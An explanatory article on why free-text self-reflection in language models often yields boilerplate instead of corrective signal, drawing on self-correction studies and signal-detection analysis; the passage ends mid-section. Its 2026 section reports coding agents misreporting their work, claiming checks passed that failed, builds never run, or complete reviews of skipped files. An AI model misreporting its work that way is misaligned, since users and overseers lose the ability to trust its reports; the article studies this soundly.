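# Why free-text self-reflection in language models often produces boilerplate rather than corrective signal

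## What it means to ask a language model to reflect

Self-reflection in large language models is the practice of having a model review its own output in ordinary prose before it continues or answers again. A developer can request it in one line of a prompt, or write a program that calls the model repeatedly and passes drafts and reviews between calls. Researchers developed the practice's present form in 2023, and it has since become a common part of agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing code or operating a browser.

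People ask a language model to reflect in the hope that mistakes are easier to recognize than to avoid. In their 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues identify this hypothesis as the basis of the simplest self-correction methods. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one to begin with.

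A reflection is text in which a model reviews its own earlier output, whether or not anyone asked it to. A boilerplate reflection uses stock wording that would fit almost any output and names no particular step, fact or fault. Corrective signal is information in a reflection that distinguishes wrong work from right work or identifies what to change.

### A review is more generated text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next given the text so far, written P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎). A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. After "all" is appended, "the" becomes the most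 likely next token, at 0.77. The formula is the same whether a person typed the earlier text or the model produced it.

A model produces a reflection through the same loop. The request to review and the review itself are both text, and the model conditions any revised answer on them. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't change. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt alters only the context and the activity that the network computes from it. A reflection can therefore affect a later answer only if it is in the context when the model writes that answer.

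Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, describe the second answer y₂ as a draw from p(y | x, y₁), the model's distribution over answers given the task x and its first answer y₁. If the model also writes a review r, the distribution is conditioned on r as well. From experiments mainly on five models released between mid-2024 and January 2025, they concluded that "conditioned re-generation" describes the process better than error-driven revision does. This conclusion rests on their measurements and does not follow from the formula alone. Conditioning on a draft could make the right answer more likely, because checking a finished list, for example, is often easier than producing it. It could also make the second answer worse. Huang and colleagues described feedback as an additional prompt, which may not help with the question and may lead the model away from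 an answer that was already the best it could give.

### Three reflections on one wrong answer

Suppose a user asks a model how many even divisors 252 has. The right answer is 12: the numbers are 2, 4, 6, 12, 14, 18, 28, 36, 42, 84, 126 and 252. The model lists all of these but puts 21 among them, counts the entries and answers 13. The user then tells it to review its work. It might write any of the following:

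- "I have gone through the steps again. They are consistent and I find no errors. The answer stands."
- "This kind of question is easy to get wrong, and there may be a slip somewhere in the working."
- "The list contains 21, which is odd. Without it there are 12 even divisors."

The stock approval is boilerplate because it would fit just as well under a translation or a travel plan. The vague doubt sounds more critical and happens to be justified here, but the model could as easily have written it under the answer 12. If the model acted on this doubt, it might remove 21, add a fourteenth number, or recount and get 13 again. Only the diagnosis specifies what to change, and once the context includes the words "there are 12 even divisors", 12 becomes the natural continuation.

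The diagnosis also meets two standards for useful feedback from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). It is specific, because it identifies a concrete phrase in the output to change, "21", and actionable, because it contains a concrete step that would probably improve the output, removing that phrase.

A reflection can be specific and actionable and still be false. For example, "The list contains 18, which does not divide 252" is false because 18 times 14 is 252. A model that followed this advice would delete 18 and get the right count, 12, even though the list would still wrongly include 21. A correct final answer therefore does not prove that the reflection found the error.

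### Four places to put a reflection

Developers differ in when they ask the model for a review and what they let it see as it writes. Most use one of four arrangements.

A model can be asked to reflect during a task by filling in a checklist at intervals. Fan Huang tested a plain version of this in *ReFlect* (2026). The model worked in the ReAct pattern, which alternates a written thought, an action such as a search, and the resulting observation. After every three steps, it had to fill in five points: the current state, consistency with earlier steps, assumptions, direction, and whether to continue. A check this early could catch 21 before the model counts the list or any later step builds on the count. But the model filled in the checklist in the same stream of text as the work, and no program acted on the entries. Most of the completed checklists that Huang audited, all from the 2024 model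 Qwen2.5-72B, were stock approvals.

A model can be asked to review its answer after finishing it. Huang and colleagues first prompted the model for an answer, then asked it to review that answer and produce feedback, and then repeated the original question with the feedback attached. One review prompt read "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." In another, they told the model to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect and to report any serious problems. They allowed up to two rounds of feedback and revision, so a single question could require five calls to the model instead of one. Some methods skip the written feedback and prompt the model directly for a better answer, which Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement.

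A separate critic call has its own prompt and a context that needs to contain only the task, the draft and the criteria for judging it. The critic can be the same model or a different one. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of such a system for building web applications. One agent wrote the application, and another used it in a browser as a user would and filed the bugs it found. The engineer separated the roles because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it, even when it was plainly mediocre. Separation did not by itself remove the leniency, because the evaluator was also a language model and tended to be generous toward another model's output. But tuning a standalone evaluator to be skeptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

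In the remaining arrangement, the model writes down a lesson, and a program stores it and adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. A recent version is "dreaming", which Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes, and curates the agent's memory. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn from their mistakes*, each run reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, and builds a new memory from them while leaving the old one intact. A mistaken lesson can mislead many later attempts.

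### The two procedures of 2023

Much of the later work builds on, or argues with, two methods from March 2023. Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, improves a single piece of output by alternating critique and revision. One language model plays every part, with no further training:

1. The model receives the task, along with a few worked examples, and writes a first draft.
2. The same model receives the task and the draft, along with examples of specific and actionable feedback, and writes feedback on the draft.
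3. A program decides whether to stop. Depending on the task, it stops after a fixed number of rounds or when it finds a stop signal, such as a high enough score, in the feedback.
4. Otherwise the model receives the task with all the drafts and feedback so far, writes a new draft, and the loop returns to the second step.

Madaan and colleagues ran at most four rounds, using OpenAI models up to GPT-4. In one example, the task is to write code that adds the numbers from 1 to N. The first draft adds them one at a time in a loop. The feedback is that this is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and the next draft uses it. If the feedback also determines when the program stops, a stock approval ends the procedure with the draft unchanged.

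Reflexion, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, concerns agents that can try a task more than once. It divides the work among an Actor, an Evaluator and a Self-Reflection model:

1. The Actor attempts the task and leaves a record of its actions and of what came back.
2. The Evaluator turns the record into a score, which may be no more than success or failure.
3. The Self-Reflection model reads the record, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes an account of what went wrong and what to do differently.
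4. A program adds this lesson to a memory, which usually holds between one and three of them.
5. The Actor starts the task afresh with the lessons in its prompt. The loop runs until the Evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, likens the lesson to a post-mortem placed at the head of the next prompt. Writing the lesson is the difficult step, because a bare "failed" does not identify which of thirty actions caused the failure, and the Self-Reflection model has to work that out from the record. In a simulated household, for example, Shinn and colleagues often saw an agent proceed as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. A useful lesson has to trace the failure back to that mistake, long before the attempt visibly broke down.

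### Where the information comes from

Self-Refine and Reflexion also differ in where their feedback comes from, which matters more for judging results than the order of their steps. In Self-Refine as described above, the feedback comes from the model alone. Huang and colleagues named this setting intrinsic self-correction, meaning that the model revises with no outside information beyond the original task. External feedback is further information from outside the model. Kamoi and colleagues list many sources, including code interpreters, search engines, proof assistants, people, stronger models and the correct answers.

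In the divisor example, a model working intrinsically has only the question and its own list. That is enough in principle to find the error, since 21 is plainly odd. A teacher who marks the answer wrong gives external feedback, but the model still has to find the error. A short program that tests every number up to 252 and prints the even divisors gives the model nearly everything it needs to correct the list.

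The way a reflection step is arranged does not determine where its information comes from. A critic call to the same model without tools is still intrinsic, however stern its prompt. Anthropic's evaluator could click through a live application, so its bug reports contained facts that were not in the builder's draft. Reflexion used both kinds of feedback. On questions with known answers, Shinn and colleagues scored each attempt by comparing it with the correct answer. In the simulated household, they tried both a language model as judge and a hand-written rule that called for a reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. For programming, the model could write its own tests. This is a mixed case because a real interpreter runs the tests, but they may be based on the same misunderstanding that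 produced the bug.

External feedback can also reach the model as free text. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, discusses Self-Refine and Reflexion alongside CRITIC, which requires a check with a tool such as an interpreter or a search engine before it accepts a revision. Fan Huang notes that CRITIC still delivers its critique in ordinary prose, so a language model must interpret the tool's result.

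Confusing the two settings can make reflection look more effective than it is. Huang and colleagues re-examined Reflexion and a similar method using models from 2023, and traced the reported gains on reasoning questions to the program's use of the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Users usually don't have those answers when they ask a model for help.

### Reasoning models

In all these methods, a person or a program asks for the review. A reasoning model, which is trained to write out long working before it answers, may review its work unprompted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these systems have become mainstream since January 2025, and that they generate and compare several answers in their working before giving a final one. If such a model lists the divisors of 252 and then writes "wait, 21 is odd", that line is a reflection in the sense used here,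 and it is produced token by token like any other line. But training may have made such lines more frequent or more accurate in a reasoning model than in one that learned to answer at once. Much of the early evidence on reflection came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B, which were not reasoning models, so those results can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026.

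## How often reflections turn out to be boilerplate

The fullest count of boilerplate reflections comes from the pilot study in *ReFlect* (May 2026), in which Fan Huang tested the five-point checklist described above. Of 100 completed checklists audited, 90 were boilerplate. Huang took this as a reason to move error checking out of the prompt and into ordinary code.

### The pilot and its audit

Huang tested two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model attempted ten problems in each of six domains with each of three methods, for a total of 360 runs. The first method was step-by-step reasoning in a single pass. The second was ReAct, a pattern of thought, action and observation. The third added the checklist to ReAct after every three steps, so comparing it with plain ReAct isolates the checklist's effect.

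The domains were competition mathematics (AIME), logical deduction (ProofWriter), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite), household planning (ALFRED), calculations from financial reports (FinQA) and questions about scientific papers (QASPER).

Qwen filled in the checklist with almost the same text from one run to the next. It first wrote that it had computed the intermediate result, then "Consistency check: No contradictions with earlier steps." In the next two lines it wrote that there were no unsupported assumptions and that it was making good progress toward the goal, and it ended with "Decision: Continue." The text includes no details of the problem, so the "intermediate result" could be a company's revenue or the position of a mug.

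Huang called a completed checklist, or block, substantive if it identified a genuine issue or led to a change of course. A boilerplate block was a formulaic statement that there were no issues and the work should go on. For Qwen's 100 blocks, the published percentages work out to these counts:

| Domain | Blocks | Boilerplate | Substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 20 | 14 (70%) | 5 (25%) |
| SWE-bench Lite | 21 | 18 (86%) | 2 (10%) |
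| ProofWriter | 20 | 19 (95%) | 1 (5%) |
| ALFRED | 19 | 19 (100%) | 0 |
| FinQA | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 |
| QASPER | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 |
| All | 100 | 90 (90%) | 8 (8%) |

One AIME block and one SWE-bench block fell into neither class. More than half of the substantive blocks came from AIME, and Qwen produced none in three of the six domains.

The 95% confidence interval for the boilerplate rate, the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. It is probably too narrow, because it treats the 100 audited blocks as independent observations. Qwen wrote an average of 1.7 reflections per run, or about 100 over its 60 checklist runs, so the audit must have included nearly all of them. Many blocks therefore came from the same run as another block, and a model that has filled in a form once is likely to fill it in the same way again.

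### Changed answers, loops and truncation

A reflection changed the answer in one of Qwen's 60 checklist runs, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of Llama's 60. The confidence intervals are 0.3% to 8.9% for Qwen and 0% to 6.0% for Llama, so the true course-correction rate could be a few percent, but one in five is very unlikely. Qwen's eight substantive blocks came from three different domains, so at least two runs contained a substantive reflection but kept their answer.

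The checklist also caused looping in 4 of Qwen's 60 runs and 14 of Llama's, with the model repeating the same phrase dozens or hundreds of times. Typically it reached an answer, wrote a question such as "is this correct?", restated the answer and asked again until it reached its length limit. This almost never happened with the other two methods. The intervals for these looping rates are also wide, at 2.6% to 15.9% for Qwen and 14.4% to 35.4% for Llama.

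Huang lists truncation as a separate problem from looping. The checklist added 30% to 60% more text, and 15 of Llama's runs, a quarter of the total, hit the output limit. But Huang describes loops as running until the output limit, so 14 of those 15 may be the 14 runs that looped. Llama also gave a final answer in 98% of its checklist runs. In nearly all of the truncated runs, the limit therefore cut off text that came after an answer, which makes truncation a poor explanation for wrong answers.

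### Did the checklist make results worse?

The checklist never had the best score outright in any domain for either model. Huang makes a stronger claim, that it never outperformed either baseline, but the published results contain two exceptions, both on ALFRED. Qwen recalled 93% of the required actions with the checklist and 90% with plain ReAct. Llama scored 60% on the order of the actions with the checklist and 50% without it. Direct prompting beat both methods in each case.

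The accuracy results also cover only four of the six domains, leaving out SWE-bench and QASPER. With ten problems per domain, each problem is worth ten percentage points. On AIME, both models fell from 10% with plain ReAct to 0% with the checklist, a loss of one problem each. These results give no sign that the checklist helped, but the samples are too small to establish that it did harm.

### A puzzle about contradictions

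Huang's contradiction rates seem to conflict with the audit. Huang reports that 52% of Qwen's checklist runs and 42% of Llama's had a contradiction, compared with 10% and 12% under plain ReAct, and describes this as substantially more contradiction detection. If the models really found contradictions in about half of their checklist runs, their reflections did much more than the audit suggests.

The paper gives no counting rule. The count may come from a search for words such as "contradiction", which would include the line "No contradictions with earlier steps". The arithmetic supports some explanation of this kind. For Qwen, 52% of 60 runs is 31 runs, but the audit found only eight substantive blocks, which can account for at most eight runs. Plain ReAct had contradictions in six runs without any checklist. Adding those six still leaves at least 17 of the 31 runs unexplained. A word search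 doesn't fit perfectly either, because Qwen repeated a template almost verbatim that should have triggered it in more than 31 runs. Until someone recounts the transcripts, the 52% and 42% are poor evidence that either model detected anything.

### What the 90% covers

The boilerplate rate comes from one model, one prompt and one random seed. Huang extends it to models of roughly 70 billion parameters, but there is no comparable count for Llama because 85% of its runs contained no proper reflection block. Llama mostly wrote its own checklists after each observation. Huang describes these as identical boilerplate but gives no count.

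The prompt probably raised the rate of boilerplate. Qwen had to complete the same five headings every three steps, whether or not anything worth reviewing had happened. Anyone who fills in a form that often will start to repeat themselves, even if they look at the work each time. The same model might write something quite different if asked just once to find the weakest step in a finished solution.

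The paper also doesn't report who labeled the blocks or whether a second person would have labeled them the same way, which matters because someone has to judge whether an issue is "genuine". By contrast, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, published their definitions of eight types of reasoning step, including reflection, and had two people independently label the steps in each of 31 traces of model reasoning. Agreement on the type was 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

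The audit's most serious gap is that it didn't check whether the approved work was sound. "No issues" is the right verdict on a sound step. The pilot's low scores suggest that much of the work was unsound, but some of those scores look unreliable. With direct prompting, Qwen scored 1 out of 10 on FinQA and 3 out of 10 on ProofWriter in the pilot, but 82% and 78% in the paper's main experiment, which used 50 problems per domain, including the pilot's ten. Huang distinguishes the pilot's scoring from the later scoring and mentions rescoring FinQA. The pilot may therefore have marked many right answers wrong, and some of the 29 stock approvals in these two domains may have been correct.

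The AIME results are stronger evidence. Qwen scored only 4% with direct prompting in the main experiment, and it solved none of the ten problems with the checklist, so 14 boilerplate blocks came from runs that ended in a wrong answer. Still, a block written after the third step could accurately report three good steps if the mistake came later. Huang's later experiments did compare verdicts with correctness, but those were verdicts on answers, not mid-task checklists.

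### "Everything looks good" in 2023

The Self-Refine paper reports an earlier case of boilerplate feedback. Madaan and colleagues had models write short Python programs to solve grade-school word problems, then critique and revise those programs in a loop. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) gave the feedback "everything looks good" in 94% of instances, and revision raised its score only from 74.8% to 75.0%.

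Unlike the ReFlect audit, these figures allow a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT approved its own wrong answers. If the 94% and the 74.8% describe the same set of first answers, about 25 in every 100 answers were wrong, but only 6 in 100 received feedback other than approval. Even if all 6 of those were wrong, ChatGPT would still have approved about 19 of the 25 wrong answers, or roughly three quarters.

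Most of the answers ChatGPT approved were nevertheless right, between 73% and 80% on the same assumption. But ChatGPT approved nearly every answer, and 74.8% of all the answers were right. Learning that it had approved an answer could therefore raise a reader's confidence in that answer by about five percentage points at most.

The wording is uniform partly because ChatGPT was repeating a phrase from the researchers' feedback prompt. A worked example in the prompt included the instruction to "check if everything looks good" and marked a correct piece of code with "looks good". But in the same example, the researchers also wrote that the code contained an error and asked what it was, which should have made approvals rarer.

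Madaan and colleagues also read 70 samples of feedback by hand, from mathematics and code optimization, and found most of it actionable. They chose 35 successes and 35 failures rather than a random sample, so this needn't contradict the 94%. They attributed 33% of the failures to feedback that misplaced the error, 61% to feedback that suggested an unsuitable fix and 6% to a faulty revision. These categories cover all the failures and exclude cases in which the feedback found nothing wrong, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often that happened.

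Some of the empty feedback was critical. Madaan and colleagues classed 30% of a sample of problems with dialogue feedback as generic. Their example is a complaint that a reply "is not specific and does not provide any details or examples", which would fit most short replies. Weaker models of the period sometimes failed to produce a review. Vicuna-13B returned blank feedback in one published transcript. *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a case in which Flan-T5 copied part of the question when asked why an answer was wrong.

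### Hard cases for the definition

A reflection counts as boilerplate based only on its wording, regardless of whether its verdict is true or the model checked anything. This makes some reflections hard to judge.

A short approval of sound work is boilerplate, but it may also be what the designer wants. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding ethical reflections to a model's training text. Under its instructions for judging those reflections, a brief "all good" is acceptable when a text raises no ethical concern, while a long summary of harmless content is a failure. A model that did flawless work could therefore reasonably have a boilerplate rate of 100%, so the rate does not measure errors.

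Even stock approvals can help separate right work from wrong, if the model doesn't also write them after bad work. Lee and colleagues sorted the reflections in model reasoning into positive, uncertain and negative, based on the verdict and not on how specific the wording is. "That looks right" is as generic as anything in Qwen's checklists, but if a model writes it after good steps and "that can't be right" after bad ones, the choice of phrase is informative, though ChatGPT in 2023 hardly ever wrote the second.

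Conversely, a model can write a specific reflection without checking its answer. For the divisor problem, it might write, "The list gives 13 even divisors of 252, which answers the question." This reflection isn't boilerplate, because it cites details from the draft, but it repeats the mistake and contains no corrective signal.

One test for boilerplate is to move a reflection to a different problem and see whether it still fits. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on a method for training models to reflect, includes this test. In one example, a reflection on a number theory problem included advice to use arithmetic modulo 7, which is no help with the geometry problem it was moved to. GPT-4 rated 78% to 91% of reflections as containing relevant information when paired with their own problem, and 8% to 15% when paired with another. The test would identify Qwen's template as boilerplate because it would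 still fit after a swap, but it would class the sentence about 13 divisors as specific even though that sentence is useless.

Generic wording can also follow a real check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running tests or opening the finished file to inspect it as verification by a command-line agent, but not a bare statement that the result "looks correct". An agent that runs a test suite, sees every test pass and writes "no issues found" has therefore verified its result, even though the sentence is boilerplate. An auditor has to read the agent's actions as well as its reflection to know whether it checked.

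A last kind of reflection is specific but confirmatory, meaning it leaves the answer unchanged. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) divides reflections in model reasoning into "rethinks", which revise the strategy, and "rechecks", which verify an earlier result. A recheck such as "18 times 14 is 252, so 18 belongs on the list" tests a particular fact and could have exposed an error. It fits neither of Huang's classes well, since it raises no issue and isn't formulaic. If the ReFlect audit counted reflections like this as boilerplate, its 90% figure is somewhat too high.

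### Models of 2026

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an audit of stock wording in the reflections of models released this year. Tao and colleagues extended their revision experiments to GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, but they measured changes in the answers, not the language of the reviews. The 90% for Qwen2.5-72B and the 94% for gpt-3.5-turbo therefore describe older models, and nobody has shown that current models write boilerplate at similar rates.

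The closest recent work examines the reports coding agents write for users after finishing a task. These aren't quite reflections, since they are meant to inform the user rather than improve the work, but they often include statements about what the agent checked. Researchers have compared those statements with the record of what the agent did, which the ReFlect audit did not do.

Studies of coding agents' reports on their own work have found many false or incomplete statements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found unfaithful claims in 37.24% of the reports it sampled. *AgentLens* (2026) found overstated or unverifiable claims of validation in 13 of 32 reviews of agents' work. Some agents said checks had passed when they had failed, and others announced a successful build without having run one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites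 a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

The language of these reports can be quite specific. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit by GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 model, of a web application in which researchers had planted four defects. The agent's report listed what it had covered, including authentication, the separation of customers' data, database helpers and outbound connections. It didn't mention that the agent had never opened 25 of the 100 files, most of them in one layer of the application, and a search for stock phrases would not have caught this omission. The agent had read all four files with planted defects in full and found two of the defects.

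## When a reflection carries corrective signal

A model's reviews carry signal about errors when it flags wrong answers more often than right ones. That means P(flag | wrong), the share of wrong answers it flags, is higher than the false-alarm rate, P(flag | right), the share of right answers it flags. The wording of a review can mark it as boilerplate, but these two rates are needed to determine whether reviews help tell wrong answers from right ones.

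A model that approves everything expresses doubt about 0% of its right answers and 0% of its wrong ones. A model that expresses doubt about a random 30% of its answers has a rate of 30% for both, and its reviews are just as uninformative. Estimating these rates requires a sample of reviews for which someone knows whether the work was right, which the audit of Qwen's checklists lacked.

### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

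A model may miss its errors because it can't tell them from right answers, or because it rarely flags anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that a checker has some amount of evidence against each answer, and flags the answer if the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the typical evidence against wrong answers and the typical evidence against right ones, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, gives the standard formulas. With H for P(flag | wrong), F for P(flag | right) and z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, they are:

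d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A d′ of zero means that the flags carry no signal, and a positive c means that the checker is reluctant to flag.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025. They asked it 7,227 trivia questions, showed it each of its answers, had it reply Y or N on whether the answer was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so H was 32% and F was 2%. These rounded figures give a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 1.3. Kumaran and colleagues report 1.67 and −1.34. Their c has the opposite sign because they count approvals instead of flags.

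Gemma approved most of its errors, but its verdicts still carried a good deal of signal because it was about 16 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. In 1,000 answers at its first-pass accuracy of 75.5%, it would flag about 78 of the 245 wrong answers and about 15 of the 755 right ones, so about 84% of the flagged answers would be wrong. Its approvals are much less informative, since about 82% of approved answers would be right, compared with 75.5% of all answers.

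With the same sensitivity but a threshold at the midpoint, Gemma would flag about 79% of its wrong answers and 21% of its right ones. Per 1,000 answers, that is 193 errors caught and 160 false alarms. A sterner prompt can shift the threshold this way, making the model flag more right and wrong answers without getting better at telling them apart. The threshold is also not fixed for a given model. When Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma answers it had not written, its bias toward approval shrank, with c between −0.78 and −0.14 on their scale. Its sensitivity also rose, to 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones.

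### The break-even rule

Even an accurate flag is useful only if the revision that follows does more good than harm. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, P(fix | wrong) the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and P(break | right) the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × P(fix | wrong) − a × P(break | right)

As Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out, this is an exact identity and not a model of behavior, since every gain is a fixed answer and every loss is a broken one. Accuracy rises only if:

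P(fix | wrong) > a / (1 − a) × P(break | right)

Suppose that 80 of 100 first answers are right and that revision breaks 5% of those, or four answers. To raise accuracy, revision must fix more than four of the 20 wrong answers, or more than 20%. In general, the share of wrong answers fixed must exceed the share of right answers broken multiplied by a / (1 − a), where a is the accuracy of the first answers. The multiplier is 4 here, and Reitich notes that it rises from 3 at an accuracy of 75% to 19 at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time and breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers can't gain from revision even if it fixes every error.

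Whether revision improves a model's accuracy depends partly on how many of its first answers were right. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports results for two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 that each fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model, tested on grade-school word problems, changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 25.5 percentage points, because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. The 70B model, tested on yes-or-no reading questions, changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones but lost 1.1 points. About 89% of its first answers were right, so it needed to fix about 46% of its errors to break even.

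Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to work out how often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it makes right ones wrong. Reitich applied the identity to a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 answers right, then 183 after reviewing its own work. The model may have made eight right answers wrong and fixed none of its nine errors, or made 17 wrong and fixed all nine.

A measured rate applies to one combination of model, prompt, task and context. In a test on short programs, Reitich gave the revising model an extra artifact written by another model. The revising model broke 100 of the 357 programs that had passed their tests, compared with 28 without it, although the task, the first program and the core instruction were the same.

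The fix rate has two parts, as *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) sets out. If a system revises only the answers it has flagged, then:

P(fix | wrong) = P(flag | wrong) × P(repair | flagged and wrong)

P(break | right) = P(flag | right) × P(break | flagged and right)

A model that flags half of its wrong answers and corrects 40% of those has a fix rate of 20%. If it also flags 10% of its right answers and breaks half of those, its break rate is 5%. If the model starts at 80% accuracy, the fixes and breaks cancel out and its accuracy stays the same, even though it flags wrong answers at five times the rate of right ones.

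The product doesn't hold if a model also revises answers it has approved. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, but also 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. It approved wrong answers so often that more than a third of its changes to them came after an approval. A program that stopped at each approval would have prevented those changes.

If the fix and break rates stay constant, repeated rounds of reflection move accuracy toward P(fix | wrong) / (P(fix | wrong) + P(break | right)). A 20% fix rate and a 5% break rate lead to 80% accuracy, whatever the starting accuracy. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defined equivalent rates, the Confidence Level for the chance of keeping a right answer and the Critique Score for the chance of fixing a wrong one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extended them to repeated rounds and found that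 accuracy could pass the ceiling of intrinsic self-correction if an outside check stopped the model from revising right answers. In practice, the rates may get worse from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became less and less able to recognize right answers that remained in the correction loop.

### What ReFlect's verifiers accepted

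After the checklist pilot, Fan Huang tested nine ways of checking finished answers, each on 300 problems, again using Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in 2024. If a check rejected an answer, a separate step could write a reflection and try again. Huang reports a "false-positive" rate for every check and, for five of them, how often the retry was correct. A linter here is a program that applies fixed rules to the output's format.

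| Check | "False positives", Llama | "False positives", Qwen | Correct after retry, Llama | Correct after retry, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written critique | 76% | 90% | – | – |
| Running code | 79% | 91% | 44.4% of 9 | 11.1% of 54 |
| Linter | 87% | 84% | 10.9% of 55 | 13.5% of 89 |
| Written critique with rules | 94% | 83% | – | – |
| Linter comments passed to the retry | 77% | 91% | 22.2% of 9 | 11.1% of 54 |
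| Oracle and linter | 87% | 87% | – | – |
| Linter used to discard samples | 98% | 86% | – | – |
| Linter and running code | 80% | 83% | 15.9% of 63 | 16.3% of 118 |
| Another model, gpt-4o-mini | 84% | 90% | 15.9% of 77 | 12.9% of 59 |

The abstract describes these figures as the models accepting a wrong answer in at least 76% of cases. That is a share of the wrong answers, or 1 − P(flag | wrong). The appendix defines the rate as the fraction of problems where the check marked a wrong answer correct, which could mean a share of all problems or of all accepted answers.

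The choice matters because most answers in this series were wrong, with accuracy of only about 17% to 22%. If 80 of 100 answers are wrong, a checker that accepts everything has a "false-positive rate" of 80%, because 80% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A good checker that catches 40 of the 80 wrong answers and accepts 19 of the 20 right ones still has a rate of 68%, because 40 of the 59 answers it accepts are wrong. Yet its P(flag | wrong) is 50% and its P(flag | right) is 5%, which is far better discrimination than a reader would guess from the 68%.

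The retry counts suggest that the abstract uses the wrong denominator, at least for Llama. With the code-running check, Llama retried only nine of 300 problems. If each rejection led to a retry, the check rejected at most nine of roughly 240 wrong answers, so it accepted at least 96% of them, not the reported 79%. But about 80% to 83% of the 291 accepted answers would have been wrong, which is close to the reported figure. This inference fails if the check skipped most of the problems, as some variants in the series did when several sampled answers agreed. Qwen's row is harder to explain, because if 91% of the answers it accepted were wrong, they were wrong more often than its answers in general, and the check was doing harm.

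Whichever denominator is used, the table doesn't give P(flag | right), the rate at which a model flags its right answers, so we can't tell from the table whether any of the checks carried signal. A model that accepts 76% of its wrong answers might also accept 76% of its right ones, in which case its flags carry no signal. Or it might accept nearly all of its right ones, as Gemma did, in which case a flag is evidence of an error.

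The strangest row is the oracle, which Huang describes as an upper-bound reference in which the verifier sees the correct answer. A checker that compared each answer with the key should accept hardly any wrong ones, whichever way the rate is computed, but the figure is 87% for both models. Huang doesn't explain this. Part of the reason may be that any score below 1.0 counts as wrong. Some domains give partial credit, so an oracle could reasonably accept a nearly complete answer that still counts as wrong. The linter, which ran alongside the oracle, may also have decided some of the verdicts.

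Huang concludes from the narrow range of 76% to 98% that verification itself is the bottleneck, regardless of mechanism or model. The oracle row counts against this, because a verifier with the answer key has almost nothing left to verify. If the rate barely changes when the checker receives the answers, it most likely does not measure what its name suggests. The plain linter also provides no evidence about self-review, since it involves no model judgment and a wrong answer can be perfectly formatted.

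Huang puts the retry success rate at 5% to 16%, but the rates in the table range from 10.9% to 44.4%. The 44.4% comes from four successes in nine attempts, which is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 19% to 73%. The larger samples, of 54 to 118 retries, all have rates between 10.9% and 16.3%. The rates count all correct answers after a retry, including any that were right before it, so the repair rate for wrong answers may be lower still. The low rates suggest that these two models seldom recovered after a rejection. They are weaker support for Huang's claim that better feedback would not have helped, because a complaint about format doesn't identify which step of a model's reasoning failed.

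### People and models under the same procedure

In July 2026, Tao and colleagues published a more direct comparison of revisions to right and wrong answers, by both people and models. Each participant answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and its explanation, and could keep or change the answer. The earlier answer could be the participant's own, another person's or another model's.

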